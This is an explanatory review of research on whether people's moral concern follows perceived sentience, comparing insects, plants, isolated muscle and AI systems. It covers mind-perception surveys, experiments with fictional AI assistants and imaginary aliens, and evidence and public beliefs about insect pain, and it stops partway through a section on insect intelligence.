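# Does moral concern follow perceived sentience? Insects, plants, muscle tissue and AI systems compared

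## The question and how it is measured

Moral psychologists study which things people are reluctant to harm, and why. A common hypothesis is that people are more reluctant to harm a thing the more they think it can suffer or feel enjoyment. But people might instead spare things because they are intelligent, because they are animals with a backbone, or simply because they are alive. Everyday cases seldom show which explanation is right, because these properties tend to occur together. A dog feels pain, learns its name, has a backbone and is alive, while a plate has none of these properties, so all these explanations predict that people will mind hurting the dog more.

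Insects, plants, isolated muscle and AI systems are more instructive because each has only some of the properties. An insect is alive and can learn, but it has no backbone, and people disagree about whether it feels anything. A plant is alive but has no nervous system. Isolated muscle is animal tissue that researchers grow or keep alive outside a body, sometimes to move a small machine called a biohybrid robot. It twitches but is not part of an animal. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can solve hard problems but is not alive. People can also imagine a combination not found in nature, an AI system that has a chatbot's abilities and feels pain.

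### Terms

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, so how they treat it matters for its own sake. A baby is the standard example. A parked car is not a moral patient, because someone who scratches it wrongs the owner. Ladak (2023), in *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?*, uses "moral standing" for the same idea. A thing has moral standing if its interests count in their own right, and its interests are whatever makes things go better or worse for it. On this broad definition of interests, a plant has an interest in sunlight, but people dispute whether such an interest counts.

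Moral concern is an attitude, the degree to which a person thinks or acts as if a thing is a moral patient. A man who apologises to his robot vacuum cleaner after kicking it shows a little moral concern, but his apology is not evidence that anyone can wrong a vacuum cleaner. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy* (Banks, 2021) distinguishes three questions about robots: whether a robot can be a moral patient, whether it ought to count as one, and whether people perceive it as one. Psychological experiments measure the perception, but many papers label their scales "moral standing" or "moral patiency", which sound like facts about the thing.

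Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as the pain of a dog with a burnt paw. It is narrower than consciousness, which covers experience of any kind. Ladak points out that an AI might one day see colours without finding any of them pleasant or unpleasant, which would make it conscious but not sentient. Perceived sentience is how much sentience a person attributes to a thing, rightly or wrongly. Intelligence is the capacity to learn, reason and solve problems. A chess program has some intelligence, but few people think it feels bad when it loses. Vertebrate status is whether something is an animal with a backbone, such as a frog but not a crab. Many laws on animal research use this distinction to define which animals they cover.

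### Experience and agency

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, used a web survey to test psychologists' long-held assumption that people see minds along a single scale, from less mind to more. Respondents saw pictures and short descriptions of thirteen characters. Seven were living humans: a fetus, a baby, a girl of five, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God, and Kismet, a robot that responds to people with facial expressions and babbling.

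Each survey dealt with one question. A respondent who picked the pain survey, for instance, compared all 78 pairs of characters, marking on a five-point scale which one was more capable of feeling physical or emotional pain. Eighteen surveys covered mental capacities and six covered personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. In all, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

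The researchers derived experience and agency from the answers to eighteen surveys, each covering one capacity. For each capacity they averaged each character's scores, then calculated how closely the capacities rose and fell together across the thirteen characters. A principal components analysis, which replaces many overlapping measures with a few underlying ones, reduced the eighteen capacities to two dimensions that together explained 97% of the variation. The larger one, which the researchers named experience, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The smaller one, agency, covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought, and God scored high on it but low on experience.

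Gray and colleagues then compared these dimensions with the personal judgments. One survey asked which character it would be more painful for the respondent to harm. The answers correlated 0.85 with experience and only 0.26 with agency. Judgments about deserving punishment for causing a death correlated 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. Liking a character, wanting to make it happy and wanting to save it from destruction correlated with both dimensions. Which dimensions go with wanting to protect a being therefore depends on whether protection means not hurting it or saving it from destruction.

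This result is the main source of the hypothesis that concern follows perceived sentience, but it comes from a small sample. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* explains that the correlations were calculated across the thirteen character averages, so the sample size for this purpose is thirteen, however many people took the survey. The characters were not a random sample of things with and without minds, but if they had been, the usual formula would give a range of about 0.56 to 0.95 for the 0.85 correlation and about −0.34 to 0.71 for the 0.26 correlation. The difference between the two correlations narrowly met the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

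The capacities also overlap more than the labels "experience" and "agency" suggest. Gray and colleagues used a statistical method that forces the two dimensions to be uncorrelated, but a single capacity can load on both. Consciousness loads 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, and thought loads 0.68 and 0.73. The published loadings imply a correlation of about 0.9 between the capacity to feel pain and the capacity to think across the thirteen characters. Because the characters that feel are nearly always the ones that think, the set provides little evidence about which of the two capacities people care about. It also contained no insect, plant or piece of tissue, and its only machine was a robot with a face.

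"Experience" is also wider than sentience, because it includes pride and personality, which are not simply matters of feeling good or bad. Later studies often narrow the measure. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) asked only about pain and pleasure, which comes close to sentience as defined above. For agency, they asked about making plans and exercising self-control, which is quite different from intelligence in the ordinary sense.

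### Three meanings of "tracks"

The sentence "concern tracks perceived sentience" can make three different claims, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

The claim that moral concern follows perceived sentience can be about entities, meaning that, on average, people are more reluctant to harm the things they credit with more feeling. The correlation of 0.85 reported by Gray and colleagues is a finding of this kind. Testing such a claim requires ratings of feeling, intelligence and life for a large and varied set of entities, chosen so that feeling does not always occur together with intelligence or life. *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* extends the evidence to 1,255 participants in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines, and in every country the moral standing of entities was most strongly related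 to their perceived sentience. Adding countries strengthens the evidence that the pattern holds across people, but researchers need more unusual entities to test whether moral concern follows perceived sentience itself or something that usually accompanies it.

The claim that moral concern follows perceived sentience can also be about differences between people who judge the same entity. People who think an ant feels a great deal should then be more reluctant to crush it than people who think it feels nothing. Testing this requires many people to rate the same entity, with some allowance for respondents who give high ratings to everything. This claim could be false even if the claim about differences between entities is true. For example, everybody might rank dogs above ants both on feeling and on the wrongness of killing, while people who disagree about whether ants feel are all equally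 willing to put down ant powder. Ladak and colleagues come close to testing the claim about people with a model that includes a separate baseline for each participant and each of fourteen AI systems. In that model, each extra point of perceived experience on a 100-point scale was associated with 0.43 extra points of moral concern, compared with 0.20 for each extra point of perceived agency.

People differ in more than their beliefs about feeling. Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences*, found that moral consideration of AI was also associated with positive emotions and with techno-animism, the belief that machines can have spirits. They also analysed eight existing indices of moral consideration and found three underlying dimensions, one of which was mind perception. If a measure of moral concern includes mind perception, a correlation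 between the two is built into the measure.

The strongest claim is that changing how much a person thinks a thing can feel will change that person's concern for it. Correlations of either kind cannot establish this, because the influence may run the other way. Someone who has already decided to eat an animal has a motive to think that it feels little, and Banks cites evidence that watching a robot suffer may lead people to infer that it has a mind. Some philosophers go further and argue that a thing's moral status comes from how people interact with it, without first establishing anything about its mind. Lima, Zhunis and colleagues (2021), in *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, tested a version of that idea with AI-generated paintings in two experiments with 140 and 263 participants. Interacting with the art had no significant effect on the moral standing that participants gave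 the system behind it. This was a narrow test, and other kinds of interaction might still have an effect.

To show that perceived sentience causes moral concern, an experiment must randomly assign people to read different descriptions. Ladak, Harris and Anthis, in *Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, used a conjoint design, in which researchers vary many features of an imaginary machine at once and estimate the effect of each. The experiment must also check that the descriptions changed perceived sentience without changing rival properties. This is difficult because describing one property can change how people perceive another. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, described a fictional assistant named Corion. People who read that Corion acts independently and sets its own goals rated its sentience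 about 30 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than people who read about a version without autonomy, although neither text attributed feelings to it. In a separate experiment, a description of Corion's feelings raised its perceived autonomy by about 37 points.

Those results alone could not show whether extra concern for a feeling Corion came from its feelings or from its supposed independence. The researchers then crossed the two descriptions, so that some readers met a Corion that feels but cannot act on its own, and others met one that acts on its own but feels nothing. This nearly eliminated the spillover. The autonomy text accounted for about 2% of the variation in perceived sentience that the other parts of the design left unexplained, compared with 62% and 74% for the sentience text in the two crossed experiments. Fictional machines suit this method because readers will accept almost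 any account of an assistant they have never heard of, whereas a text about an ant that feels nothing may conflict with what they already believe about ants.

### Measures of concern

Researchers measure concern in several ways.

- Wrongness ratings ask how morally wrong it would be to harm the thing; Ladak and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100.
- Standing scales ask how much moral consideration a thing deserves, or how far inside the circle of moral concern it belongs, and Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2022), in *Moral Expansiveness Around the World*, studied the breadth of that circle in 36 countries.
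- Trade-offs force a choice between two things, as when a respondent must harm one character or let one be destroyed.
- Donations and other payments show what people will give up for a thing, and Lima and colleagues report earlier work in which people offered more money to systems that expressed emotion.
- Delay before striking is the time that passes between an instruction to hit a thing and the blow.

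Most of the evidence consists of ratings because they are cheap to collect, but respondents have nothing at stake when they give them, and the ratings don't show their reasons. A person may call it wrong to smash a robot because it would suffer, because it belongs to someone, or because smashing it shows bad character. Ladak and colleagues acknowledge that their questions cannot fully separate concern for an AI from concern for its owner, though a supplementary analysis led them to doubt that ownership explains their findings. Measuring how much people pay or how long they hesitate puts something at stake, but it also brings in other motives. For example, a person may hesitate to damage an expensive robot for fear of having to pay for it.

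### What each account predicts

The table shows where each of the five things would fall if concern followed only one property. The sentience column assumes the common beliefs that insects feel something and that plants, muscle and current chatbots feel little or nothing. Because the hypothesis is about perceived sentience, someone who believes that trees suffer would fill in that column differently.

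| | Perceived sentience | Intelligence | Vertebrate status | Aliveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | Middle | Low to middle | Bottom | Top |
| Plants | Bottom | Bottom | Bottom | Top |
| Isolated muscle | Bottom | Bottom, level with plants | Bottom, since tissue from a vertebrate is not an animal | Top, if living cells are enough |
| Present chatbot | Bottom | Top for problem-solving, lower for planning and self-control | Bottom | Bottom |
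| Imagined AI that feels pain | Top | Level with the chatbot, if equally able | Bottom | Bottom |

All five things have the same value in the vertebrate column, so no ranking of them can support that account. Testing it requires adding a vertebrate such as a mouse or a fish, but people probably think a mouse feels more than a beetle does, so the two properties would again vary together.

Whether comparing an insect with a chatbot can separate the effect of sentience from that of intelligence depends on what the researcher asks. Participants in the study by Ladak and colleagues credited an ant with more planning and self-control than any of the fourteen AI systems, including ChatGPT. If intelligence is measured that way, the sentience and intelligence accounts both predict more concern for the ant, so the comparison can't distinguish them. Comparing two AI systems that differ only in whether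 they feel pain is a better test of sentience, and comparing a plant with the AI that feels pain separates sentience from life. Plants and isolated muscle should receive equal concern on every account, unless people deny that a strip of muscle is alive in the sense that matters to them. If people care more about one than the other for any other reason, none of the accounts in the table covers it.

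Such reasons exist. Ladak and colleagues also asked about a river. Participants gave it very low ratings for experience and agency, but still thought that harming it was more wrong than harming any of the AI systems, and that it deserved more moral concern than they did.

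## Studies that compare many beings at once

*The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing*, by Bastian Jaeger and Maarten Bosten, is the widest test of whether perceived sentience predicts moral standing better than other mental capacities do. Earlier studies had mixed results and mostly Western participants, although psychologists often described the link between sentience and concern as a general feature of moral thinking. Jaeger and Bosten recruited people aged 18 to 74 in six countries through the online platform Toloka, with an average of about 209 per country. In every country, perceived sentience predicted moral standing more strongly than agency and the other capacities did.

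This finding only ranks the predictors. Sentience could come first in every country even if agency also mattered a good deal, or if all the capacities together left much of the variation in concern unexplained. It is also unclear how far the study tests intelligence. *Attributions of moral standing across six diverse cultures*, a 2024 working paper, gives the capacity for intelligence as an example of agency, while the 2026 article describes agency as the capacity to navigate the world and social relationships. These descriptions would sort some things quite differently. A chatbot that can do algebra but has no physical surroundings to navigate would fit the first better, and an ant, which finds its way around and lives in a colony, would fit the second better.

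People can agree that sentience matters and still rank things in different orders. Jaeger (2025) describes a separate study of more than 6,500 people from 41 cultural groups. It examined the usual order of moral concern, in which family ranks above the rest of a person's own group. On average, each group followed that order at 11 of the 13 steps between neighbouring positions. Groups culturally closer to the United States, where researchers first observed the order, followed it more closely. Cultures differed most when people compared abstract environmental targets with particular animals.

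### Exceptions within a high correlation

Perceived feeling and moral concern can correlate strongly across entities even when there are large exceptions. Suppose that people rate twenty things, whose scores for perceived feeling run from 1 to 20. Nineteen receive a concern score equal to their feeling score, but the one with a feeling score of 1 receives a concern score of 10.5, halfway up the scale. The correlation is still 0.93. Someone who saw only that number would reasonably conclude that concern follows perceived feeling, and would miss the one thing that people protect for another reason. The river in the 26-entity study by Ladak and colleagues is a real exception of this kind.

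The correlation also depends on which entities a study includes. If the list runs from rocks to people, nearly everyone agrees about the extremes, and those extremes raise the correlation most. Perceived feeling might predict moral concern much less well for the entities in the middle, whose feelings people disagree about.

Averaging over participants can also change which mental capacities seem to belong together. Some studies find that people see two dimensions of mind, agency and experience, while others find three, resembling body, heart and mind. *A question of perspective* (Bögemann, Harris and Nestler, 2025) accounts for both results by separating differences among the rated beings from differences among the raters. The dimension that best distinguishes a dog from a robot may therefore differ from the one on which two people disagree about the dog.

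### Torture and killing

Many studies of moral standing do not specify a harm. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, compared torture and killing. They expected perceived experience to make torture seem worse, because torture hurts, and perceived agency to make killing seem worse, because death ends a being's plans.

In their first experiment, 149 people in the United States and Canada compared two sadists. One shoots random victims painlessly, and the other captures victims, tortures them briefly and lets them go. Some participants read about animal victims and the others about human ones. They answered on a scale from 1 (torture is much worse) to 7 (killing is much worse). On average, participants rated torture as worse when the victims were animals (3.00) and killing as worse when the victims were human (4.53).

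In the second experiment, 161 British undergraduates made the same comparison for eleven animals and eleven kinds of human, this time on a six-point scale. They also rated how much each being can think (agency) and feel (experience). They judged torture worse than killing for every animal and for seven of the eleven humans, including a baby, an athlete and a bus driver. For the CEO, doctor, accountant and teacher, they judged neither clearly worse. In a statistical model that controlled for whether the victim was human, each extra point of perceived agency moved the answer 0.21 points towards killing being worse, and each extra point of perceived experience moved it 0.12 points towards torture being worse.

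These effects are in the predicted directions but small. Moving from the bottom to the top of the five-point agency scale would shift the answer by less than one point. The students' answers about themselves also fit the prediction badly, since they rated their own agency among the highest but leaned heavily towards torture being the worse thing to suffer. Myers and colleagues suggest that people imagine their own pain especially vividly.

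A single scale from torture to killing is also ambiguous, because a shift towards killing may mean that the participant thinks killing is worse or that torture is less bad. The third experiment therefore asked each of 163 students to judge only one of the two acts. Each student saw all 21 possible pairs of seven beings. For each pair, they said which of two criminals they would stop, which act was morally worse, which criminal was more evil, and which deserved more punishment. The researchers averaged the four answers into one score. A positive score means that students condemned harm to that being more than harm to the others.

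| Being | Perceived agency (1–5) | Perceived experience (1–5) | Condemnation of torture | Condemnation of killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.89 | 4.92 | +0.67 | +0.85 |
| Orangutan | 4.21 | 4.30 | +0.44 | +0.53 |
| Dog | 3.65 | 4.08 | +0.35 | +0.51 |
| Octopus | 3.11 | 2.85 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| Cow | 2.80 | 3.17 | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| Pigeon | 2.45 | 2.58 | −0.59 | −0.50 |
| Ant | 2.66 | 2.19 | −1.01 | −1.01 |

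Each additional point of perceived experience predicted about 0.46 points more condemnation in both groups. Perceived agency had no detectable effect once the model included experience. For example, students thought the ant slightly better than the pigeon at thinking and planning but less able to feel, and they condemned harm to the pigeon more. Only the pigeon has a backbone, which could also have affected their judgments. Being human made a difference beyond perceived mind, mainly in judgments of killing.

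The evidence against agency is weaker than it appears from the model. Across the seven averages in the table, experience correlates 0.96 with condemnation of torture and 0.98 with condemnation of killing. The correlations for agency are also very high, at 0.88 and 0.91, because agency and experience correlate 0.95 with each other. In addition, two of the four questions about experience were about empathy and about complex emotions such as compassion and guilt, which arguably require some thought. Part of the apparent effect of feeling could therefore be an effect of thinking.

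The second and third experiments seem to conflict because their participants answered different questions. When people judge whether it is worse to torture or to kill the same being, they lean more towards saying killing is worse if they perceive more agency in it. But they rely mainly on perceived experience to judge which of two beings it is worse to kill. Anyone who claims that concern follows perceived sentience therefore has to specify the harm and what it is being compared with. The wording of the judgment matters too, because participants in the third experiment thought killing a human was worse than torturing one but wanted the torturer punished more harshly.

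This affects any comparison of insects, plants and AI systems, because people usually harm them by swatting, cutting down or deleting them, which is closer to killing than to torture. If a questionnaire asks only how wrong it is to "harm" each of them, one participant may picture an ant dying at once and another someone pulling off its legs.

### Intelligence and harmfulness

Intelligence looks more important in some other research. In *When meat gets personal, animals' minds matter less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) found that it played a major role in people's concern for animals in the abstract. They began from the puzzle that many Westerners are outraged by the eating of dogs but comfortable with the eating of pigs, although there is strong evidence that both species are highly intelligent.

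Hot Air's *The lie that many people who eat meat tell themselves* (2016) describes one of Piazza and Loughnan's studies, in which participants considered pigs of either high or low intelligence. Participants expected a man called John to give the intelligent pigs much higher moral standing, but information about the pigs' intelligence had no significant effect on their own judgements. Piazza and Loughnan conclude that people treat intelligence as important but disregard it when it would count against their own behaviour.

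The pig result alone could mean that participants think intelligence is irrelevant and merely expect John to disagree. But intelligence did affect participants' own concern for animals in the abstract case, which makes that reading less likely. So a small correlation between intelligence and concern in a study that includes pigs and cows could reflect people's reluctance to apply a standard they accept elsewhere.

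*Animal Images Database*, which validated 120 pictures of animals for use in research, briefly reviews studies of how people judge animals' capacities to think and feel. It reports that people tend to see the two as going together, but that each increases moral consideration when researchers vary them independently. People who want to eat an animal often deny that it has either capacity. These experiments are compatible with the six-country result, because sentience can be the best single predictor while intelligence also has an effect.

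Piazza, Landy and Goodwin (2014) argue in *Cruel nature* that earlier research overlooked harmfulness, which they define as having a harmful rather than a benevolent disposition, and that it matters at least as much to moral standing as feeling and intelligence do. They found that an animal's harmfulness lowered its moral standing independently of how much people thought it could feel or how intelligent they thought it was. The effect depended mainly on the animal's disposition rather than its power to do harm, and it came mostly from concern for human welfare. People could therefore give a wasp less concern than a bee without believing that wasps feel less.

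Learning that a being is harmful may also change how people see its mind. *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* reports six studies in which participants gave harmful agents less moral standing, and a statistical analysis traced this loss to participants attributing less agency to them. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that harmfulness has an effect independent of intelligence. Both could be right, because agency also includes self-control, which an intelligent being may seem to lack. Either way, a study that compares a dangerous animal with a harmless one, or a threatening AI with a helpful one, has to account for harmfulness before attributing a difference in moral concern to sentience.

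### Imaginary aliens

In *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, Mazor, Risoli and colleagues asked people about imaginary aliens so that existing opinions about real animals wouldn't affect the answers. They borrowed the idea from Piazza and Loughnan, who had found that people were more likely to object to eating an animal or an alien after learning that it was intelligent. Mazor and colleagues ran three main experiments, with 50, 212 and 390 English-speaking adults.

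Participants read about pairs of almost identical alien species. In one pair, both species could see and learn simple rules, but only one could distinguish very similar shades of red. Participants then learned that a fire had trapped a group of each species and that scientists could save only one group. They chose which group should be saved, then rated how conscious each species was, using their own understanding of the word "conscious".

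The fire scenario always included ten aliens with the special feature, but the number without it depended on earlier participants' choices. If a participant saved the ten, the next participant saw one more alien without the feature, and if not, one fewer. Over about a hundred participants, this number settles near the point where people are equally willing to save either group. A final value of 15 would mean that participants valued ten aliens with the feature as much as fifteen without it.

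In the second experiment, the value was highest for distinguishing similar shades, at 16.20. It was 14.63 for learning to connect a flash of light with a treat that comes a second later, which scientists use as a test of conscious perception. Rubbing off a fleck of dirt seen in a mirror, a standard test of self-awareness, had a value of 12.57, and having the same DNA building blocks as humans had a value of 12.18. The number of limbs made no difference, at 10.07. In the first experiment, which was much smaller, size also seemed not to matter, even though one species weighed a gram and the other 45 kilograms.

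Features that made aliens seem more conscious also tended to make people save them. Across the eight features, the correlation was 0.73 in the second experiment (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.95) and 0.69 in the third (−0.02 to 0.94). Both estimates are very uncertain because there were so few features. Without the two features related to self-awareness, the correlation was 0.99 in both experiments. The third experiment included a planned test of dropping each possible pair of features, and dropping these two gave the best fit, so the exception appeared in both experiments.

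Mirror recognition and hiding when caught stealing show that perceived consciousness and moral concern do not always rise together. Mirror recognition raised consciousness ratings more than any other feature but affected rescue choices less than colour discrimination did. Hiding when caught stealing also made aliens seem more conscious, by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, but its value in the rescue choice was 9.72, which is no advantage. This is perhaps because an alien that hides after stealing seems sly as well as self-aware, which would fit the work on harmfulness, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

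Mazor and colleagues think their results fit the views of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who tied moral status to the capacity to suffer, better than Immanuel Kant's emphasis on self-awareness. The evidence that the results fit Kant poorly is stronger than the evidence that they fit Bentham and Mill well, because the researchers asked about consciousness rather than sentience, and telling two reds apart is neither pleasant nor painful.

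The comparison closest to a test of sentience was between two alien species in the first experiment. Both had good and bad moods and disliked the cold, but only one would put up with more cold for sweeter berries. That feature had a value of 12.00 after short chains of ten participants, compared with 14.40 for the two visual abilities together. Because both species could feel good and bad, the comparison doesn't show how much people care about whether a being can feel at all. The visual abilities may also have made aliens seem more intelligent, and participants did not rate intelligence.

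### Concern as a cause of perceived mind

Participants in the alien experiments chose whom to save before they rated consciousness, and they could go back and change their answers before moving on, so it is hard to tell which judgment influenced the other. People who saved the aliens with human-like DNA also rated those aliens as more conscious than the others, while people who saved the other group rated the two species about the same.

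Mazor and colleagues offer three explanations. People may value human-like biology because they take it as a sign of consciousness. Something else, such as a religious conviction, may make people both favour human-like beings and believe they are more conscious. Or the moral decision may shape the belief about consciousness, because people who let the human-like aliens burn may afterwards prefer to think that those aliens were no more conscious than the rest.

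Research on meat supports the possibility of this last kind of influence. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs et al., 2024) repeated two earlier studies with large samples and found support for the original hypotheses. The first was that people attribute less mind to animals they consider suitable to eat. On its own, this could mean only that people choose to eat animals they already think have little mind. The second was that meat-eaters attribute less mind to food animals after being reminded that meat involves suffering. This is better evidence of motivated belief, because the reminder makes the thought of the animal's feelings less comfortable without giving people any reason to think it is less capable of feeling.

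Perceived feeling can increase concern while a lack of concern also lowers perceived feeling. Discover's *Do Animals Think and Feel Like Us?* reports a 2026 cross-cultural study in which most people said that animals feel but do not think as humans do. Karri Neldner, one of the study's first authors, said that the mental capacities people attribute to animals determine the animals' moral status, and that this can let people justify using animals for food, medicine or entertainment. If both effects occur, the correlation between perceived feeling and concern will overstate how much a change in perceived feeling would change concern. The problem is probably worst for things that people routinely kill or use. Someone spraying a wasps' nest has a motive to think that wasps feel little, whereas few people have anything to gain from a belief about whether imaginary aliens feel.

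An additional experiment by Mazor and colleagues tried to test directly whether people favour red-blooded beings because red blood suggests consciousness. Its 502 participants read about three alien species that differed only in the colour of their blood. Half also read that all three were equally conscious and experienced the world in exactly the same way, while the other half read that the three kinds of blood had the same temperature. Participants then read that a fire had trapped eleven green-blooded, ten red-blooded and ten yellow-blooded aliens. If red blood is favoured because it suggests consciousness, the information about equal consciousness should weaken the preference.

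Telling participants that the aliens were equally conscious had no detectable effect on how many saved the red-blooded ones. In that group 29 of 251 did so, compared with 23 of 251 in the temperature group. Participants told that consciousness was equal still preferred red blood to yellow by 29 to 4. Some people seem to favour beings biologically like themselves for reasons unrelated to how conscious they think those beings are. But 445 of the 502 participants saved the eleven green-blooded aliens, the largest group, so the comparison between red and yellow is based on the choices of 57 people.

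## Insects and the vertebrate line

Some participants in the alien experiments seemed to favour beings that are biologically like humans, whatever those beings feel. A similar preference could explain why people who would not hurt a mouse swat flies and put down ant powder. If concern follows perceived sentience, they do so because they think flies and ants feel very little. But they may also think insects are too stupid to matter, or care less about them because they are distantly related to humans, have no backbone or are disgusting.

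### What people believe about insects

In June 2021 the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,963 people in the UK, where the government had proposed an animal welfare bill that covered only vertebrates. Respondents said how far they agreed that each of fourteen animals can feel pain and that it is sentient. They also said whether people should take the animal's pain into consideration if it can feel pain. The table gives the percentage who agreed for ten of the animals, weighted to match the UK population.

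| Animal | Can feel pain | Is sentient | If it can feel pain, people should consider that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 99 | 96 | 96 |
| Lobster | 83 | 59 | 78 |
| Octopus | 81 | 73 | 78 |
| Fish | 77 | 58 | 80 |
| Honey bee | 73 | 58 | 81 |
| Shrimp | 62 | 46 | 67 |
| Caterpillar | 58 | 43 | 53 |
| Fly | 54 | 36 | 42 |
| Ant | 51 | 42 | 49 |
| Mealworm | 44 | 32 | 44 |

Most respondents thought that bees, caterpillars, flies and ants feel pain, and only 14% disagreed about flies. So people who swat flies generally do not firmly believe that flies feel nothing. For each animal, fewer respondents agreed that it is sentient than that it feels pain, even though anything that feels pain is sentient by the usual definition. Many respondents must have thought that sentience requires more than feeling pain, or been unsure what the word means. A survey that asks only whether insects are "sentient"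 will therefore underestimate how much feeling people attribute to them.

The last column is the best test of the hypothesis because the question told respondents to assume that the animal feels pain. 35% of respondents rejected the idea that people should consider a fly's pain, compared with 6% for a honey bee's. If people cared only about whether an animal can feel pain, their answers should be about the same for every animal.

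Some respondents may have overlooked the "if" and just repeated whether they think the animal feels pain. Across the fourteen animals, the percentages for pain and for consideration correlate at 0.97. But overlooking the "if" cannot explain why bees score 8 points higher on consideration than on pain while flies score 13 points lower. That difference could arise because respondents believe flies feel pain only faintly, or because they dislike flies.

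The answers don't support the idea that moral concern depends on whether an animal is a vertebrate. More people thought that lobsters feel pain than thought that fish do, and fish and honey bees scored equally on whether people should consider their pain. The percentages for consideration drop sharply in two places, by about 13 points each time, but neither drop separates vertebrates from invertebrates. The first is between dogs, cows, pigs and chickens, which all scored at least 94%, and all the other animals, including fish. The second is between shrimp and a group of caterpillars, ants, mealworms and flies.

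Beliefs in the United States are similar. *Identifying trends in reporting on the ethical treatment of insects in research* (Perl, Kissinger and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 65% of American adults said bees can feel pain and 27% were unsure. For ants the figures were 56% and 32%, and for termites 52% and 35%. In another survey, 47% believed insects used as livestock feed can feel pain.

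*Cutting-edge exploration of insect utilization in ruminant nutrition*, a review of insects as feed for cattle and similar animals, describes a survey of 361 American adults in which only 15% opposed feeding insects to livestock. Among those who supported the practice or had no view, 26% named insect welfare as a risk. These respondents evidently thought that insects can fare badly but did not oppose using them as feed.

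People do take insects' feelings into account when researchers ask about particular ways of killing them. *Humane refinements improve public willingness to fund future research in entomology*, a survey of 665 adults in the US and 696 in the UK, covered five common research practices: watching behaviour, training insects with unpleasant stimuli, dissecting them alive, testing poisons on them and collecting them by lethal methods. Participants had a lower opinion of practices that kill insects, and a lower one still of practices that injure insects or expose them to something noxious before death. Both kinds of practice kill the insects, so the extra disapproval probably reflects concern about pain. Participants were also more willing to fund each kind of research after reading about a change that improved the insects' welfare than after a neutral change. For live dissection and lethal collecting,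 the welfare change turned an overall wish to cut funding into a wish to increase it. However, reading about improvements to insects' welfare may itself suggest to people that insects can suffer.

### The evidence that insects feel pain

Scientists have no direct test for pain in an animal that cannot describe it. In the Vox interview *What’s more likely to be sentient* (2026), the philosopher Jeff Sebo explains that they instead look for markers, which are features that go with feelings in humans, such as nursing a wound or responding to painkillers, and treat a collection of them as evidence. DeGrazia's *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status* (2020) lists six markers: receptors that respond to damage, a suitable brain, protection of injured body parts, learning to avoid harm, a response to painkillers, and trade-offs between avoiding harm and meeting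 other needs. A rat makes such a trade-off when it endures an electric shock to reach water it badly needs. DeGrazia thinks that a strong case for pain needs at least the receptors and the brain, and that an animal with all six markers very probably feels pain.

Insects show several of these markers. In *Crickets, Eaten by the Billions, May Feel Pain*, Dier (2026) reports an experiment in which scientists briefly touched one of a cricket's antennae with the tip of a soldering iron, hot enough to be unpleasant but not harmful. The crickets then repeatedly groomed that antenna, whereas a simple reflex would only have pulled it away. Sebo adds that some insects become more sensitive after an injury, and that some weigh avoiding harm against other goals.

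There is also some evidence about moods and pleasure. *When Do We Start Caring About Insect Welfare?* describes an experiment in which researchers taught honeybees that one smell was good and another bad. They then shook half the bees for a minute, as a predator attacking the hive would, and tested them with ambiguous smells. Such tests rely on the idea that an animal in a bad mood expects the worst. Bumblebees roll small wooden balls for no reward, and Sebo takes this play as a sign that they may be able to feel something like joy.

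The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering* reports a review by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, the bee researcher Lars Chittka and others that checked insects against eight criteria for pain. The order of flies and mosquitoes and the order of cockroaches and termites each met six, which the reviewers called strong evidence. Both scored higher than some animals that British law already recognises as sentient.

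Such evidence has changed some minds. The philosopher Bob Fischer had argued against insect pain more often than for it, but in *The Case for Insect Consciousness* (2025) he says the evidence is mounting. Even so, Perl and colleagues say there is no scientific consensus.

The main objection is that an animal could process information about damage, and respond to it flexibly, without feeling anything. DeGrazia concedes that a creature could in principle have all six markers and feel nothing, though he thinks this unlikely. He also raises the possibility that insects are conscious but not sentient. Findings about one kind of insect may not hold for others. Mikhalevich and Powell (2020), in *Minds without spines*, point out that researchers favour bees because they are easy to train, so bees may not be typical. Sebo himself puts the probability that insects are sentient at only about 20% to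 40%.

That estimate is hard to compare with the surveys, because 54% of people believing that flies feel pain is not the same as people thinking it 54% likely. The ranking of the animals is easier to compare. Birch and Chittka's review found the strongest evidence of pain in flies and cockroaches and less in other insects, including bees, partly because scientists have studied some insects more than others. The British public, however, ranks bees well above flies. People who rate a fly's pain low do not seem to be following the scientific evidence, which makes it more likely that their feelings about flies affect what they think flies feel.

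In the same British survey, 91% of respondents agreed that people should be careful about harming an animal if experts think there is some evidence that it could feel pain. Flies meet that condition, yet only 42% said that people should consider a fly's pain. The principle was easy to agree with because the question named no animal that respondents might want to kill.

### Intelligence and neuron counts

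People who withhold concern from insects because they think insects are stupid may be wrong about insects' intelligence. Mikhalevich and Powell list experiments in which honeybees learned abstract relations such as "same" and "different", and bumblebees learned to pull a string for a reward and passed the skill on to other bees. Bees have also declined difficult choices in a test that psychologists use with rats and dolphins to find out whether an animal can tell when it is unsure.

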